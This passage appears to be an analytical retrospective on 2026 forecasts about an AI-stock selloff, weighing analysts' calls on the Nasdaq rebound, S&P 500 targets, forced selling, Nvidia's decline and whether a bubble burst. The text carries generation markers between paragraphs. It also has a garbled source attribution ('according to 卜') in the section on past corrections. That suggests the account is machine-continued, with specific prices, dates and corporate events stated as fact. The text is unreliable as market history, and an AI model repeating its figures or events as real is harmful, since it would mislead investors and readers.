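| The July fall was mainly forced selling | The Nasdaq rose 12.9% from its low to the October record | Consistent with the claim | Not proven |
| A bubble was bursting | A new record in October | Wrong about July | Still open |

### The rebound and the year-end targets

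The analysts who doubted the August rebound looked wrong for about three months. An investor who bought the Nasdaq at the July 31 close was up 8.8% on October 6 and down 4.7% on December 4. Both the doubters and Citadel Securities, which had forecast a slow climb, could claim success by choosing the date that suited them. A forecast that prices will fall again is very likely to come true eventually if it has no deadline.

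Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs had argued, more usefully, that violent price swings alone could cause more trouble for AI infrastructure shares. In October hedge funds were cutting back while the options market was pricing in larger swings, and in November Nvidia's shares slumped although its revenue had doubled. These events fit his reasoning well, but it did not include the midterm result or Huang's resignation, which probably made the fall much worse.

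Tom Lee of Fundstrat had expected AI shares to rebound later in the year. They did, but they lost much of the gain after early October.

The price targets look poor. Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley and Dubravko Lakos-Bujas of JPMorgan had both forecast that the S&P 500 would end the year at 8,000. The index came within about 2.3% of that on October 6, but it closed at 7,297.07 on December 4 and needed to rise 9.6% in less than four weeks to reach 8,000.

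### Whether construction continued

Companies did keep building, and Nvidia's revenue is the best evidence. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking machines, warned in October that supply-chain shortages would delay shipments. Its shares fell 11.8%, even though it had more orders than it could deliver.

Tesla made the clearest cut in a spending plan, lowering its 2026 capital spending forecast to about $20 billion. That is less than a tenth of what Amazon planned to spend, and Tesla also builds cars, so the cut is weak evidence about the hyperscalers. Saperstein's remark about slower data center construction matters more, but it is general and does not identify which projects companies had delayed.

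After investing in its customers and backing their loans, Nvidia said it would be "disciplined and selective" about such support, according to Croucher. Its sales over the next few quarters will therefore be a better test of the complaint about circular financing than the revenue it reported in November, which came from a period when the support was still generous.

The optimists were right that the July sell-off would not stop construction, but four months was too short to test their reasons. Data centers take so long to build that even someone who thought the boom was a bubble should have expected construction and chip deliveries to continue in the autumn of 2026. James Ooi's argument that companies would keep buying chips for their existing buildings cannot be properly tested until the first AI chips need replacing.

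Saperstein argued that slower spending on building could leave the hyperscalers with more cash and make the boom last longer, though it would hurt their suppliers.

### Quality and momentum

Wilson had expected quality stocks to replace momentum stocks and doubted that chip shares would lead the market again in 2026. His view looked wrong in early October. AMD's shares reached a record, Nvidia's market value approached $6 trillion, and the market's gains depended on fewer companies, whereas a move toward quality should have spread the gains more widely.

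Late October fits his forecast much better. By October 27, the part of the S&P 500 outside AI was heading for its best month in three years relative to the whole index, according to Goldman figures that Hedgeweek reported. On December 4, health care shares and most others outside technology again held up better than AI shares.

That only partly supports Wilson, because investors were not simply moving into stronger companies. In the worst week of November almost everything fell. On November 20, only one of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose, the one made up of household goods and food makers, as often happens when investors want safety. Meta, one of the hyperscalers that Wilson preferred to chipmakers, had also fallen sharply in October despite strong sales, but it had very little free cash flow left, so by his definition it was no longer a good example of quality.

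Two of Wilson's market levels proved less useful than they had seemed. He expected the S&P 500 to find support near 7,000. It closed about 1% below that, at 6,910.39, on November 20 and then recovered quickly, so his forecast was close enough to count in his favor. He had also said that a ten-year yield above 5% could turn a mild decline into a correction. The S&P 500 did enter a correction in November, but yields alone did not cause it, since the ten-year yield had already been well above 5% on the day of the index's October record.

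### Forced selling

The Nasdaq rose 12.9% between July 29 and October 6, as would be expected if forced selling had pushed prices too low in July. The rise also fits the optimists' view that demand for AI was strong, because there was a lot of good company news over those ten weeks. It makes a purely pessimistic account of July less likely, but it does not help distinguish between the other two explanations.

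Events in October gave the crowding account some further support. Hedge funds had bought back into chip shares in August, and their popular AI holdings came under pressure again in the autumn. Pasquariello thought crowded positions were part of the problem, but he also pointed to doubts about whether companies could find enough electricity and money for their plans. Those doubts could explain the fast selling on October 22 even if no one was forced to sell.

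The November fall is harder to reconcile with the view that forced selling explained nearly all of July's fall. The Nasdaq dropped well below its July low, and none of the main accounts of that week blamed a distressed sale like the one by Situational Awareness. Either AI companies' prospects had worsened since July, or the July prices had not been so unreasonably low, or both. Higher interest rates, the election and Nvidia's crisis gave investors reasons to pay less in November than in August.

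### Whether a bubble was bursting

The October record is strong evidence that the boom had not ended by July, since both the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 later rose above their June highs. Michael Burry's warning in early July that "the end is nigh" was at least three months early for the market as a whole. An investor who shorted the Nasdaq at its July low would have been down 12.9% by October 6.

Some parts of the boom may not have recovered. An index can reach a new high because Nvidia and AMD are rising while other AI shares remain far below their peaks. Sandisk had lost more than half its value by late July, so its shares needed to more than double to recover the loss. Some smaller bubbles could therefore have burst in the summer without bringing down the index.

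It also does not show that there was no bubble. The Nasdaq fell by a third in 1998, then rose much higher before the dot-com collapse. The record refutes only a claim about timing, which weakens Jeremy Grantham's argument less than Burry's because Grantham had given no firm date.

The autumn falls do not prove there was a bubble either, because justified prices can also fall. If buyers of a share whose payouts grow by 5% a year raise the return they require from 8% to about 8.7%, its price falls by 18%, as much as the Nasdaq fell between October 6 and November 20. Government bond yields did not rise over those weeks, so such an increase would have had to come from investors wanting more compensation for risk. An election that threatened construction, doubts about financing and an accounting examination at the largest chip company could all have led them to want more.

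Past corrections also suggested that the market could well recover. Christopher Larkin of the broker E*Trade said that only five of 15 corrections since 1983 had turned into bear markets, according to 卜. But the Nasdaq-100 had already entered a bear market by that day, so this was little comfort to investors who owned mostly large technology companies.

The critics' case was nevertheless stronger in December than in August. They had described the failure of leading shares to rise on good news as one sign of a collapse, but the evidence for it was mixed during the summer. In October, Meta's shares fell after it beat revenue forecasts, and SpaceX's fell more than 9% in a day, erasing the gain that followed its first profitable quarter. Nvidia's shares kept falling in November even though its revenue had doubled. Nvidia's fall is weaker evidence because the company was in a crisis of its own,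 but Meta and SpaceX faced no such crisis.

Burry's bet against Nvidia also looked much better. By November 20 the shares had fallen 42% in three months to $125.53, not far above the price at which his December options would pay out. He was right that Nvidia was vulnerable, but his argument was about circular financing and too many data centers, and a good part of the fall followed Huang's resignation and the reports about the SEC. The examination would support his reasoning only if it found that Nvidia's sales or profits were weaker than the company had reported.
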